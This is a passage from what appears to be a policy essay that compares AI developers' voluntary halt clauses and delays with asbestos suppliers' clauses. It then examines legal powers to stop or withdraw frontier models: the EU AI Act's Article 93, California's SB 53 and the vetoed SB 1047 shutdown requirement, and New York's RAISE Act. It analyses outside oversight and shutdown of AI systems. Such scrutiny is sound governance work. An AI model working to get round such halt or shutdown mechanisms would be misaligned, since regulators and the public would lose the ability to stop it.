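A company can also satisfy some clauses by producing a document. An asbestos customer that broke the rules could keep its supply by filing an action plan. Under Meta's 2025 framework, if a model appeared to make a catastrophe possible, the company would pause development while it investigated whether other obstacles to the catastrophe remained. If they did, Meta would add the new scenario to its framework and assess the model again, after which development might resume. This can be reasonable, since the first finding may be mistaken, but the same company makes the finding, rewrites the test and decides when the pause ends. OpenAI's clause requires working safeguards as well as a document.

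The voluntary delays of 2026 are the best evidence that AI developers' safety standards are not only for show. Anthropic held back its new models and delayed its next training run, though no rule required either. It could have declared its misuse classifiers good enough and released the models. OpenAI likewise gave up a finished model in a month when it could have sold it. The asbestos exporters never reported a comparable sacrifice.

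These delays also weaken one argument for abandoning halt clauses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulation. Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic slowed down alone, at least for a few weeks. A short delay harms a company much less than an indefinite pause, so the argument may still hold for long pauses. But Anthropic could have made a limited promise, such as to wait a fixed number of weeks whenever safeguards fell short.

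Voluntary delays cannot replace such a promise. Managers can end a delay without saying which condition has been met, and they may find a brief one worthwhile for the trust it earns from customers or legislators. Gangwar asked whether anyone else would follow Anthropic, and one developer's delay does not oblige others to do so. A capability threshold would do more if the company had to stop when a competitor's safety was at its worst, as well as when its own was. Current clauses give the company the most freedom to continue when a competitor is least safe.

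### Who outside the company can order a stop

France could close its market, so it did not have to persuade asbestos producers to invoke their supply clause. In the United States, other outside pressures (lawsuits, health fears and substitutes) had ended nearly all chrysotile use before the government banned it. But exposure limits alone did not end chrysotile use in any of the countries examined here, and producers kept selling it wherever the law and the market allowed.

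For AI, the European Union has the strongest power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

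The Act's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, also contains a halt clause. In the passage METR quotes, signatories undertake to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory still defines its own levels of risk but must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. This is the only arrangement described here that lets an outside body examine the developer's judgement and act on it.

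The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the EU market, however, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market. If the Commission barred a dangerous model, an American developer could probably keep training and using it at home. France's asbestos ban had the same geographical limit, since exporters could still sell to other countries.

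California's Senate Bill 53 mainly enforces disclosure and a company's own policy. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not require state approval for a release or give any agency the power to withdraw a model because it is too dangerous.

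The duty to comply could still give a halt clause some legal force, because the state can seek a penalty if a developer carries on when its framework requires it to stop. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may be unable to enforce the promises to delay in its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document from its portal, so readers cannot check its account of what changed.

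California had considered a stronger law, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". *The Law of Stop* quotes the bill's definition of that term, which covered the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

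New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties for breaches. Like California's law, it does not let the state block a release simply because a model is too dangerous.
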